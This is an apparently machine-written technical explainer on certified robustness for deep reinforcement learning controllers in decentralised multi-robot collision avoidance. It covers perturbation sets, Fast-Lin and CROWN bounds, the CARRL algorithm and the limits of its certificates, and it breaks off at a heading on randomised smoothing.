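# Certified robustness for deep reinforcement learning policies, and its use in multi-robot collision avoidance

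## What does it mean to certify a policy that may misread its surroundings?

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make decisions by trial and error, and engineers use these networks to steer wheeled robots and drones. The network relies on sensor readings, which are never exact. Certified robustness methods prove a limit on the harm that input errors up to a stated size can cause for a particular network. Researchers first developed these methods for image classifiers, then adapted them to single robots and, with more difficulty, to teams of robots that avoid one another without a central planner.

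*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) illustrates the problem with a robot heading to a goal while another agent moves nearby. Sensor noise or an attacker slightly shifts the other agent's observed position. The direct path now looks empty, so the network picks it, and the robot drives into the other agent. The action would have been good if the observed position had been correct. Input changes chosen to make a network fail are known as adversarial examples, and researchers have used them to make an autonomous vehicle swerve into another lane.

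In reinforcement learning, the state is the true situation, which here means where both agents are, how fast they move, how large they are and where they are heading. The observation is the state as measured by the sensors, and the observation perturbation is the difference between the two. An action is a command such as a speed and a heading, and the policy is the rule, here a neural network, that maps each observation to the next action. During training, the robot receives a reward after every action, a number that is high for reaching the goal and negative for a collision. The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one run from start to finish.

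A policy also needs some way to weigh an action's later consequences. The Q-value of action a in state s is the reward that the robot can expect to collect from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(t) | s(0) = s, a(0) = a ]

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, E is the average over random outcomes, and the discount factor γ, a little below 1, gives early rewards more weight than late ones. Nobody can compute this quantity exactly for a realistic robot, so in practice "Q-value" means a network's estimate of it. Suppose that the network, given the displaced observation, estimates 0.9 for driving straight on and 0.8 for veering left. Given the true state, it would have estimated −0.2 and 0.8. A policy that takes the action with the highest Q-value drives straight on, so an error of a few centimetres has led it to choose the worse action.

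### Robots that avoid each other without a central planner

A warehouse could have one server plan every robot's path. *Fully Distributed Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Long and colleagues, 2018) says that central planners can guarantee safety, but that the computation becomes prohibitive as the number of robots grows, the server needs reliable contact with all of them, and one failure can stop the system. In a decentralised system, each robot runs its own policy on its own observations.

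Chen, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem a form that much later work has kept. A robot knows its own goal, preferred speed and heading. Of each neighbour it observes five numbers: two for position, two for velocity and one for the radius. The neighbour's goal, preferred speed and heading stay hidden. The task is to minimise the expected time to the goal subject to a constraint at every moment,

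‖p − p̃‖ ≥ r + r̃,

where p and p̃ are the positions of the two robots and r and r̃ their radii. Since the neighbour's intentions are hidden, its next move is uncertain even when the sensors are perfect. Observation error comes on top of that.

The older solutions are geometric. The velocity obstacle that robot B creates for robot A is the set of velocities at which A would eventually collide with B if B kept its current velocity. This set is a cone, and A is safe as long as its velocity lies outside it. When both robots follow this rule, however, they oscillate. They swerve, find their original courses free again, return to them, and then have to swerve again. In *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation*, van den Berg, Lin and Manocha removed the oscillation by splitting the avoidance effort between the robots. Each robot moves to the average of its current velocity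 and one outside the other's velocity obstacle. The forbidden set for A becomes every v′ for which 2v′ − v_A lies in the original cone, where v_A is A's current velocity.

They proved that this is safe if both robots pass on the same side, and that the robots will agree on the side without communicating if each takes the permitted velocity closest to its current one. They agree because if A's smallest correction is u, B's is −u.

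An observation error can enter at that last step. Suppose that two robots approach each other head-on, with B's centre 2 cm to the left of A's line of travel. A's smallest correction is to its right. B's is to its own right, which is the opposite direction, so the two separate. Now suppose that A's sensor places B 2 cm to the right of the line, an error of 4 cm. A's smallest correction is now to its left, while B's is still to its right, so both robots move towards the same side of the corridor. Their sideways offset does not change, and they remain on a collision course. The theorem is still true, but it does not apply here because it assumes that both robots compute from the same geometry.

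Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, or ORCA, is the best-known method derived from this rule and still a common baseline. It gives a condition under which many robots can avoid each other over a short time horizon. *Towards Optimally Decentralized Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Long, Fan and colleagues, 2017) points out that ORCA assumes each robot has perfect knowledge of its neighbours' positions, velocities and shapes. ORCA also assumes that the neighbours do their share of the avoiding. The original version suits only robots that can immediately move in any direction. One adaptation for robots with ordinary two-wheeled drives doubles each robot's radius in the calculation, which keeps paths free of collisions but causes trouble in narrow passages.

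Chen and colleagues replaced the geometry with a trained network. Their system, CADRL (collision avoidance with deep reinforcement learning), learns a value function, which estimates how good a joint configuration of two robots is. To choose an action, the robot considers 35 candidate velocities, projects both robots one second ahead assuming the neighbour keeps its recent average velocity, and picks the candidate with the best result. The network first learned from 500 ORCA trajectories, then improved through simulated encounters. In random tests with eight robots, the average extra time compared with a straight run to the goal fell from 0.96 seconds with ORCA to 0.54 seconds with CADRL.

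The gain in speed came with weaker guarantees. The problem statement requires robots to stay separated at all times. In training, this constraint becomes part of a reward that gives 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision, and a smaller penalty for coming within 0.2 metres of another robot. Training on this reward makes collisions rarer but does not rule them out.

Later systems made fewer assumptions. *Motion Planning Among Dynamic, Decision-Making Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Chen and How, 2018) dropped the assumption that neighbours hold their velocity. Its network, GA3C-CADRL, takes in any number of neighbours one after another and outputs a probability for each of 11 combinations of speed and turn. It was tested on 500 random scenarios for each team size. There were no collisions with two or three agents, but collisions occurred in 0.8% of scenarios with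 four agents, 3.2% with eight, and 2.4% with ten in a larger area. These collisions happened with accurate observations and no attacker. Long and colleagues gave their network three successive laser scans of 512 raw distances each, along with the robot's velocity and the direction and distance of its goal. The network outputs a forward speed and a turning speed. Using raw scans removes the need to pick out and track individual neighbours, but an observation error can now affect any of 1,536 range readings.

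Fan and colleagues, who extended that work, say the lack of a safety guarantee is one of the main concerns about deep learning in robotics. To address this, they let the learned policy handle complex scenes and use a conventional controller in emergencies.

Recent systems can do more with less hardware, but collisions still occur. *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge, 2026) transfers a decentralised 2D-lidar policy from simulation to physical robots that serve several machines, with the robots' arms switched off. *LEARN* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) runs a policy entirely on board 47-gram drones. Each drone receives the positions and velocities of its two nearest neighbours by radio and senses obstacles with small range sensors, and the network directly sets the thrust of its four rotors. The team flew six real drones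 and up to 24 simulated ones. A mathematical safety test shapes the reward during training, but no such test corrects the drone's actions in flight. When simulated drones had to swap goals, on average 10% hit another drone and 8% hit an obstacle.

Koirala and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance*, trained a policy to imitate CADRL while observing only the nearest neighbour and exchanging learned messages with the rest. The collision rate was 3% with four robots and 6% with eight. It rose to 19% for both team sizes when two of the robots ignored everyone else. The same policy, with no extra safety layer, then controlled four small physical robots as they swapped places. Without the messages, the collision rate for four robots was 69%.

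### Which errors a guarantee covers

Any proof about observation errors has to begin by fixing which errors it includes. The perturbation set is that collection, and most authors choose a ball around a point. Everett and colleagues, in the work on certified robustness, give each component of the state its own limit εᵢ. In the simplest version the ball around the true state s₀ contains every s with

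|sᵢ − s₀ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every component i.

Separate limits for each component matter more for robots than for images. Pixels share one scale, from 0 to 255, so one ε works for all of them. A robot's observation mixes metres, metres per second and radians. It can also include components that the robot knows exactly, such as its own radius, and their limit can be zero. The shape of the ball is also a choice. With a limit of 10 cm on each coordinate, a neighbour can appear about 14 cm from its true position, along the diagonal. A round ball with a 10 cm radius would exclude that case.

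An attacker moves the observation to some point in the ball of radius ε around the true state. The robot does not know the true state, but because distance is symmetric, the true state must also lie within ε of the observation. The robot can therefore compute its guarantee on board, using the ball around what it has observed. A bound that holds for every point in that ball applies whether the error comes from a faulty sensor or any attacker, provided that the error stays within ε.

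Time adds another choice. Some guarantees allow a fresh error of up to ε at every step, however many steps there are. Others give the attacker a single budget for the whole episode, usually a limit B on the combined size of all the errors:

√( ‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δ_T‖² ) ≤ B,

where δₜ is the error at step t and T is the number of steps. Take an episode of 100 steps. With a limit of 0.1 metres per step, every one of the 100 observations can be wrong by 0.1 metres. With an episode budget of 0.1 metres, the attacker can spend the full amount on one observation or shift each of the 100 by a single centimetre. A badly calibrated sensor that is always off by 0.1 metres falls within the per-step limit, but it would need an episode budget of 1 metre. A radius quoted without this information has no clear meaning, and a budget figure can look generous while permitting very little at each step.

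Observation errors are only one kind of threat. Researchers have also attacked policies by changing the friction or the centre of mass in the simulator, by pushing the robot during an episode, and by adding a second agent trained to compete with the first. In one of those experiments, the second agent learned to distract its opponent visually instead of exerting force on it, which is an attack on observations. For multi-robot work, the important case is a neighbour that behaves unexpectedly. The two uncooperative robots in Koirala and Campbell's tests left the other robots' sensors intact, so the others could observe them correctly and still be wrong about where they would go next. Certifying a policy over a ball around each observation does not cover that error.

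### Certified, verified and empirical robustness

Empirical robustness is a policy's performance under particular attacks or noise, usually reported as a failure rate over test runs. GA3C-CADRL, for example, had no collisions in 500 random three-agent scenarios, so we can be 95% confident that its true collision rate is below about 0.6% for scenarios drawn in the same way. That bound does not apply when an adversary chooses the observation error. A common defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, but Everett and colleagues note that such empirical defences have often failed against more sophisticated attacks.

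*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes verification as showing that an existing program satisfies a formal specification. This is a requirement written in a logic precise enough for a computer to check, such as "At every moment the robots are at least r + r̃ apart." Model checking, a central technique, explores every possible execution of a discrete model of the system and ends with either a proof or a counterexample. Falsification only searches for counterexamples, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Testing a policy against a list of attacks is falsification, even when the list is long.

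A certificate is a computed bound that provably holds for every error in the perturbation set, or that holds with a stated statistical confidence. Verification typically answers a fixed yes-or-no question about a system before anyone uses it. A certificate usually includes a number and often applies to a single input. For example, it might guarantee that an action is worth at least 0.6 at a given observation for any error within ε. Authors use the two words loosely and sometimes interchangeably. In both cases, the guarantee covers only the statement proved, under the model of the world that the proof assumes.

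### From image classifiers to controllers

Certification is simplest for an image classifier. The network computes a score for each class from a photograph, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. A certificate for that photograph guarantees that no change of up to ε in the pixels would alter the label. To prove this, one shows that the lowest possible score of the winning class, over all permitted changes, still exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. The certified radius is the largest ε for which the proof succeeds. The certificate guarantees only that the label is stable, so a network that labels a cyclist as a signpost can still be certified for "signpost" with a large radius.

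Computing the exact range of a network's outputs over a ball of inputs is NP-complete for the common types of network, so the time needed can grow very rapidly with network size. Researchers therefore accept bounds that may be loose but are still valid. Bound propagation passes the range of possible inputs through the network layer by layer to obtain guaranteed limits on the outputs. One such method, Fast-Lin, can check a classifier of handwritten digits on a given image in under 200 milliseconds. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the input many times and uses the statistics of the outputs to prove stability for the noised version of the network, rather than the original. A failed check doesn't prove that an attack exists, because the bound may be too loose to rule one out.

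A policy is also a network that turns an input into a choice, so the same calculations apply to it. Everett and colleagues list three reasons why the certificate is less useful for a policy.

When a classifier's label is sensitive to small errors, the system can flag the image and leave it to a person, and most work on classifiers stops there. A robot has to act at every step, even when its choice of action is sensitive to such errors. Standing still is also an action, and may be a bad one in the path of another vehicle. The robot therefore has to choose the best action given all the states its surroundings might be in.

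Wrong actions also differ in how much harm they do. A classifier has one correct label for each image, and the usual scoring treats all other labels as equally wrong. A robot in a corridor may have no single correct action, and the alternatives range from harmless to disastrous. An observation error that changes a 12-degree turn into an 18-degree turn may not matter, while an error that changes braking into full speed may cause a collision. A certificate that only checks whether the action stays the same does not distinguish between these errors. Everett and colleagues use the Q-value to do so.

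A policy's errors can also affect its later observations, because each action moves the robot and the new position determines what it observes next. In image classification, by contrast, misreading one photograph does not affect the next. Suppose an engineer certifies the policy at each of 100 points along an undisturbed run. If an error at step 10 lies outside the certified radius and changes the action, the robot leaves that path, and the remaining 90 certificates apply to points it no longer visits. In a team, the disturbance also spreads, since neighbours observe the robot's new position and respond to it.

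### Four claims that a certificate can make

Work on certified policies uses the word "robust" for several different statements. Four of them are worth keeping apart.

| Claim | Statement that holds for every error in the perturbation set |
|---|---|
| Action unchanged | The policy picks the same action as it would without the error |
| Value bounded | The estimated Q-value of the chosen action is at least some number q |
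| Return bounded | The total reward of the episode, or its average over many episodes, is at least some number R |
| No collision | ‖pᵢ(t) − pⱼ(t)‖ ≥ rᵢ + rⱼ for every pair of robots i, j at every time t |

An unchanged action is safe only if it was safe to begin with. A policy that drives straight ahead whatever it observes would earn this certificate with an unlimited radius, even though it would hit any obstacle in its path. Trained policies can also be stable but unsafe. In the ten-agent tests of GA3C-CADRL, 2.4% of scenarios ended in a collision without any tampering with the observations. A proof of stability at those moments would only have shown that perturbations within the certified radius would not change the actions leading to the collision.

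A bound on value comes closer to guaranteeing safety, since a Q-value includes a penalty for collisions, but it is a bound on a network's estimate. If the network overrates an action throughout the ball, the lower bound can overrate it too. Even an accurate Q-value would not show that an action is safe, because it averages over outcomes. Suppose that, with the rewards of CADRL, an action reaches the goal at once with probability 0.95 and otherwise causes a collision. Its value is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 0.25, or about 0.94. A detour that is certain to arrive three steps later, at a discount of 0.97 per step, has a value of 0.97³, or about 0.91, so the riskier action has the higher Q-value. The usual calculation also allows for error only in the present observation. It reflects future errors only to the extent that the network was trained on similar ones, and Everett and colleagues describe their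 use of the value function as a first step towards dealing with feedback.

Bounds on the return cover the whole episode and therefore take the feedback into account, but reward mixes safety with progress. GA3C-CADRL reached an average reward of 0.93 per episode in training, out of a possible 1, and the paper interprets the shortfall as a sign of remaining collisions or other penalised behaviour. If every agent either arrived without penalty or collided, an average of 0.93 would mean that about one in eighteen collided. Even a bound that held for every run might not rule out collisions. Long and colleagues give a robot 2.5 points for every metre of progress and 15 for arrival, and subtract 15 for a collision. Before the small penalty for sharp turns is subtracted, a robot that covers 14 metres and then crashes collects 20 points, while one that starts a metre from its goal and arrives safely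 collects about 17. A return bound excludes collisions only if it holds for every run and no run with a collision can score above it, and designers rarely choose rewards with that in mind.

The claim about collisions differs in kind from the other three because it concerns where the robots are, while a policy only determines what command each robot sends. To get from commands to positions, a proof needs a model of how each robot moves, including how quickly it can brake and turn. It also needs a prediction of what the other robots will do while acting on their own errors, or a bound on what they could do. Certifying each policy separately is therefore not enough. For each of the two robots in the corridor, we could prove that no error within ε would change its decision to move to that side, and the two decisions together would still make them collide.

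## How does a bound on the network's outputs lead to a safer action?

A robot can use guaranteed lower bounds on Q-values to choose an action, as well as to evaluate one the policy has already chosen. It computes the bound for every available action and takes the action with the highest bound, which is the one with the best worst case. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019) turned this rule into an algorithm called CARRL in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Everett and colleagues added proofs and further tests in the longer journal version.

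CARRL leaves training alone. A deep Q-network, or DQN, first learns from accurate observations in the usual way. It takes in an observation and outputs one Q-value for each action on a fixed list. In the collision-avoidance tests, the list held 11 changes of heading, from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right. The extra computation starts only when the robot is running and its observations may be wrong. Write ŝ for the observation and B(ŝ, ε) for the ball of states around it that might be the true one. The ordinary rule takes the action with the highest Q(ŝ, a). The robust rule takes

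a* = argmaxₐ [ min Q(s, a) over all s in B(ŝ, ε) ],

which is the action with the highest minimum over the ball.

A network small enough to work through by hand shows the difference. It has one input s, the spare room ahead of the robot in metres, and one hidden unit h = ReLU(s). ReLU, the rectified linear unit, passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. There are two actions:

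Q(go) = 0.2 + 0.8h

Q(turn) = 0.5 − 0.1h

The robot observes 0.5, so h is 0.5, and the ordinary rule picks "go", which has a value of 0.6, over "turn", which has a value of 0.45. If ε is 1, the true s can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.5, and h can be anywhere from 0 to 1.5. Over that range, the value of going can be as low as 0.2, while the value of turning never drops below 0.35, so the robust rule picks "turn".

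### Why the exact minimum is hard to compute

With one hidden unit, we can find the minimum directly from the formula. Larger networks are difficult because each ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. If we knew which of these every unit did, the network would reduce to a linear function, and a standard linear-programming solver could minimise it over the ball. But a unit whose input can be positive or negative within the ball could do either, so each such unit can double the number of cases to consider. The DQN in the CARRL collision tests had two hidden layers of 64 units. If all 128 units could do either, there would be up to 2¹²⁸ cases, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

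Exact solvers rule out most cases without examining them, but the problem is still NP-complete, and even a rough answer can be hard to guarantee. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find the size of the smallest input change that alters a classifier's label to within a factor of roughly ln n, where n is the number of units. They measured the size of a change by the sum of the absolute values of its components.

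Exact solvers have become much faster. A standard test uses the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs, 300 hidden units and five outputs. Weng and colleagues noted that an exact solver called Reluplex could need a few hours for one query on a network of that size. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu queries under a limit of 116 seconds per query. Some of those queries had originally taken days or never finished.

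That is fast enough for checks before deployment, but a moving robot needs a bound for each of its actions at every step, within a predictable time.

Everett and colleagues also tested CARRL on the video game Pong, where it can compute the exact minimum at run time. The attacker shifts the image of the ball by a whole number of pixels. If the shift is at most seven pixels, there are only eight possible true images, so CARRL runs the network on all eight and takes the lowest Q-value for each action. A neighbour's position in metres has infinitely many possible values, so CARRL needs a different method for collision avoidance.

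### From a range of observations to a lower bound

CARRL adapts Fast-Lin, the bound-propagation method of Weng and colleagues. Fast-Lin replaces each undecided ReLU unit with two straight lines, one always below its output and one always above. Let z be the number entering the unit, and let l and u be limits that z cannot leave while the input stays in the ball. There are three cases:

- If l and u are both positive, the unit passes z on unchanged, and no approximation is needed.
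- If both are negative, the unit outputs zero, again with no approximation.
- If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is undecided, and Fast-Lin uses

[u / (u − l)] · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ [u / (u − l)] · (z − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve, from (l, 0) to (u, u). The lower line has the same slope but runs through the origin. In the example, l is −0.5 and u is 1.5, so the slope is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 and

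0.75s ≤ h ≤ 0.75s + 0.375.

The next step works backwards from the output. A Q-value is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. To push the sum as low as it could go, Fast-Lin uses the lower line for every undecided unit with a positive weight and the upper line for every one with a negative weight. The result is a linear expression in the numbers entering that layer, and those are weighted sums of the layer before. Fast-Lin repeats the substitution until it reaches the input and obtains

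Q(s, a) ≥ A · s + c for every s in the ball,

where A holds one coefficient for each input and c is a constant. For "go", the weight on h is positive, so the lower line applies and Q(go) ≥ 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75s = 0.2 + 0.6s. For "turn", the weight is negative, so the upper line applies and Q(turn) ≥ 0.5 − 0.1 × (0.75s + 0.375) = 0.4625 − 0.075s.

The same procedure gives the limits l and u for the hidden units. The inputs to the first layer's units are linear in s, so their limits follow directly. Those limits determine the first layer's lines, which are then used to compute the second layer's limits, and so on through the network.

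Simpler methods pass only a minimum and a maximum for each quantity through each layer. This discards information about how the quantities vary together, which can make the bound looser. For example, over the same range of s, an output of h − s has a true minimum of 0, because h equals s when s is positive and exceeds it when s is negative. Treated separately, h ranges from 0 to 1.5 and s from −0.5 to 1.5, so the lower bound on h − s is 0 − 1.5 = −1.5. The lower line h ≥ 0.75s instead gives h − s ≥ −0.25s, which is at least −0.375 because s is at most 1.5.

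What remains is to minimise A · s + c over the ball, and this has a closed formula. The worst state moves each input in the direction that lowers the sum. If every input i can be off by up to its own limit εᵢ, independently of the others, the minimum is

A · ŝ + c − ( ε₁|A₁| + ε₂|A₂| + … ).

For a ball of another shape, only the last term changes. If the ball uses the p-norm, that term is the dual norm of the products εᵢAᵢ, which is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Suppose a Q-value has coefficients of 0.3 and 0.4 on a neighbour's two coordinates, and each limit εᵢ is 0.1 metres. If the two errors can vary independently, the bound drops by 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07. With a round ball of radius 0.1 metres, it drops by √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05, because the coordinates cannot both be off by the full amount at once.

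The separate limits are CARRL's addition to Fast-Lin, which used a single ε for all inputs. An input with a limit of zero contributes nothing to the last term, however strongly the network depends on it. In the collision tests, the limits were positive only for the neighbour's two position coordinates.

In the example, the formula gives lower bounds of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.1 for "go" and −0.075 × 0.5 + 0.4625 − 0.075 = 0.35 for "turn". Swapping the roles of the two lines gives upper bounds.

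| | Go | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value at the observation | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Exact minimum over the ball | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Fast-Lin lower bound | −0.10 | 0.35 |
| Fast-Lin upper bound | 1.40 | 0.54 |

CARRL chooses "turn" because it has the higher lower bound. The bound for "turn" is exact, because its worst case is at s = 1.5, where the upper line touches the ReLU curve. The bound for "go" is 0.3 too low, because its worst case is at s = −0.5, where the lower line gives −0.375 but the real unit outputs 0.

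### Three claims about the chosen action

Everett and colleagues make three claims about what this procedure achieves. The first is about the robust rule with exact minima. If one action is worth no more than q′ at some state in the ball, and another is worth more than q′ at every state in the ball, the rule will not pick the first action. In the example, q′ can be 0.3. Going is worth only 0.2 if the way is blocked, and turning is worth at least 0.35 everywhere, so the rule rejects "go". An attacker who can shift the observation far enough can make the ordinary rule pick the worst action available.

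CARRL does not fully inherit this protection, because it uses bounds instead of exact minima. For example, if a "brake" action worth 0.1 in every state replaces "turn", going is the better choice everywhere in the ball, because it is always worth at least 0.2. But CARRL compares its lower bound for going, −0.1, with 0.1 and brakes.

The second claim is that CARRL avoids such mistakes, and picks the same action as the exact rule, whenever the bounds rank the actions in the same order as the exact minima do. The rankings are certain to match if no unit is undecided, because every bound is then exact, and a robot can check for undecided units as it chooses an action. When the rankings differ, Everett and colleagues do not guarantee that CARRL picks the action with the best worst case, and they rely on experiments to show that its choices are still useful.

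The third claim is the certificate. It limits how much value the robot gives up by not knowing the true state s₀:

0 ≤ max Q(s₀, a) − Q(s₀, chosen action) ≤ (highest upper bound of any action) − (lower bound of the chosen action).

In the example, the limit on the loss is 1.4 − 0.35 = 1.05. The loss reaches this limit if the true s is 1.5, because going is then worth 1.4 and turning is worth 0.35.

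CARRL does not minimise this loss. In the same example, the robot could lose at most 0.3 by going ahead, when the way is blocked and turning is worth 0.5 against 0.2, but it could lose 1.05 by turning. CARRL protects against the lowest outcome, whereas a rule that minimised the largest possible regret would have picked "go". Going would also be better on average, at 0.65 against 0.44, if the error were equally likely to be anywhere in the range. The worst-case rule makes sense when a low value stands for a crash and a missed gain stands for a delay, but a Q-value does not record whether it stands for a crash or a delay.

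The certificate can also be much looser than necessary, because the highest upper bound and the chosen action's lower bound may occur at different states. For "go", it would have been 1.4 − (−0.1) = 1.5, five times the true maximum loss. Weng and colleagues tighten the certificate for classifiers by bounding the difference between two outputs directly. For Q(turn) − Q(go), the same lines give an upper bound of 0.64.

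Everett and colleagues also propose a variant that penalizes each action for the width of its range of possible values. With a small penalty, the robot still mainly avoids bad outcomes. As the penalty grows without limit, the robot ignores performance and picks the action whose value depends least on the observation.

### Policies without Q-values

Many collision-avoidance policies, such as GA3C-CADRL, output a probability for each action. The network computes a score for each action, called a logit, then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Everett and colleagues apply the same bounds to the logits and choose the action whose logit has the highest lower bound. If the policy is meant to sample its actions, the robot can instead apply softmax to the lower bounds and sample from the resulting probabilities.

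The same calculation can be applied to a softmax policy's logits, but the result means something different. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit at a given state leaves the policy unchanged, yet it can change the robust choice. Suppose the ball contains two states, where action A has logits of 2 and 0 and action B has logits of 1 and 1. The minima are 0 for A and 1 for B, so the robust rule picks B. If we add 5 to both logits at the second state, A has 2 and 5, and B has 1 and 6. The minima are now 2 for A and 1 for B, so the rule picks A, although the policy's probabilities have not changed at either state. A lower bound on a logit also does not guarantee any amount of reward, so it does not support the second claim in the earlier table, a bound on value.

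### Running time and tighter bounds

On a desktop processor, a collision-avoidance decision took 1.85 milliseconds on average with bounds and 0.30 milliseconds with the plain network. For cartpole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, the averages were 0.68 and 0.24 milliseconds. The program bounds all actions in parallel. Both averages with bounds are short enough for a robot that decides ten times a second, but the collision-avoidance time had a standard deviation of 1.62 milliseconds, and a real-time controller has to allow for the slowest decisions.

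Fast-Lin gains this speed by computing looser bounds. Weng and colleagues compared it with Reluplex on small networks for recognising handwritten digits, with 20 units per layer. For one network, Fast-Lin certified changes of up to 0.031 per pixel, on a scale where black and white differ by 1, while the smallest change that altered the label was 0.078. Across these networks, the certified change was two to three times smaller than the smallest change that altered the label, but Fast-Lin was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

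The bound gets looser as the ball grows. Suppose ε in the example is 3 instead of 1. The exact minimum for "go" is still 0.2, since the unit never outputs less than zero, but the Fast-Lin bound falls from −0.1 to about −0.97. The exact minimum for "turn" falls to 0.15. The exact rule would now choose "go", but CARRL would still choose "turn". Everett and colleagues found a smaller gap in their trained network. With a large ball, the lowest value they found by sampling for one action was 0.3, and the bound was 0.16.

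Tighter bounds matter only when they change the chosen action. Everett and colleagues replaced the Fast-Lin bounds with tighter ones from a linear-programming solver, which uses all the linear constraints on each unit together instead of just one lower and one upper line. For ε below 0.1, both sets of bounds led to the same action on more than 99% of the steps in 60 episodes, so the extra computing time made little difference for small errors. The actions differed more often as ε grew.

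Newer tools get tighter bounds without that solver. The lower line through the origin can have any slope from 0 to 1 and still stay below the ReLU curve. Fast-Lin always gives it the slope of the upper line. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, which chooses the slope for each unit separately and includes Fast-Lin as a special case. Everett and colleagues call adding CROWN to CARRL a minor change and leave it for future work. In the example, a slope of 0 gives Q(go) ≥ 0.2, which is exact, so CARRL would no longer brake when going is better everywhere. But no single slope is best for every output. For h − s, a slope of 0 gives a lower bound of −1.5, while a slope of 1 gives the exact bound, 0. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a later method, α-CROWN, which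 therefore searches for the slopes that give the highest final lower bound.

Another way to tighten a bound is to split the ball, bound each part and keep the lowest result. Splitting the example's range at its midpoint, 0.5, raises the Fast-Lin bound for "go" from −0.1 to 0. Splitting the lower half again, at 0, gives the exact 0.2, because the unit is no longer undecided in any part. Tools can also split on the state of a unit, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains how β-CROWN builds these cases into the backward pass, so that a graphics processor can bound thousands of them at once without a linear-programming solver. With enough splitting, the method becomes exact.

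The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines these ideas and was one of the three that solved all the aircraft queries. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that one backward bounding pass takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient calculation, and that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts of the ball simultaneously. A robot with such a processor and a network as small as CARRL's could plausibly compute far tighter bounds at every step than those of 2019.

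Larger networks remain difficult to verify. On 60 deliberately hard queries about image classifiers in the 2026 competition, the best tool settled 38. The tools also make mistakes, which matters for any robot that relies on their certificates. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. Some disagreements come from rounding, since many of the methods assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs on rounded numbers.

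### From the network's estimate to real reward

Even a tight bound limits only the network's output, not the reward that the robot really collects. Lütjens and colleagues assume that training has made the network match the optimal value function Q*, which gives the reward that the robot would collect on average if it acted optimally after its first action. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021), a later tutorial, repeats this assumption, but no practical training method guarantees that it holds for a deep network.

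If the network's outputs are always within some amount e of Q*, Everett and colleagues suggest subtracting e from every lower bound and adding e to every upper bound, which makes the bounds valid for Q* as well. With e = 0.1, turning in the example is worth at least 0.25, and the limit on the loss rises from 1.05 to 1.25. The choice of action stays the same, since all the lower bounds drop by the same amount, but it may no longer be the right choice, because the true minimum for "go" could now be as high as 0.3 and for "turn" as low as 0.25. Also, nobody knows e for a trained network. The error is likely to be largest in situations that were rare in training, and Everett and colleagues point out that very cautious actions can take the robot into such situations.

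Even if the network had learned Q* perfectly and the certificate were correct at every step, a robot running CARRL could still collect less than the "guaranteed" value. Q* assumes that the robot acts optimally at every later step, which requires it to know the true state each time. But the robot will keep receiving wrong observations and acting cautiously because of them.

Suppose that after turning, a robot must pass another agent on the left or on the right, and that one side is blocked. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, a collision gives −0.25, and the discount factor is 0.97. With accurate observations, the robot always picks the free side, so Q* for turning is 0.97 at every state in the current ball, and the lower bound is also 0.97. But suppose that an observation error within ε can make the robot mistake the blocked side for the free one. The robot may then collide, for a return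 of −0.25 × 0.97, or about −0.24. The certificate at the first step was valid, but it covered only error in the first observation.

One response is to change the definition of value. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) studies a Q-value in which the attacker is still present at the next step:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ min Q(s′, a′) ].

Here s′ is the true next state, a′ is the action that the ordinary rule picks after seeing a falsified version of s′, and the minimum is over all falsified versions within ε. The same definition applies again at s′, so the attacker is also present at every later step. The paper proves that the ordinary Q* already satisfies this equation if small errors never change which action is optimal. In that case, Q* does not overstate the reward the robot can collect under attack. This condition fails for the robot choosing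 a side, because an error within ε can swap the free side with the blocked one.

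## How does adding random noise guarantee an action or a total reward?

Randomised smoothing needs only the network's outputs on noisy copies of the input, whereas bound propagation needs the network's weights. The bound that propagation gives on a Q-value, which is the network's estimate of future reward, covers error in one observation. Smoothing applied to whole episodes can bound the reward that a robot collects, but the robot has to act on observations with added noise.

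### From a vote under noise to a certified radius

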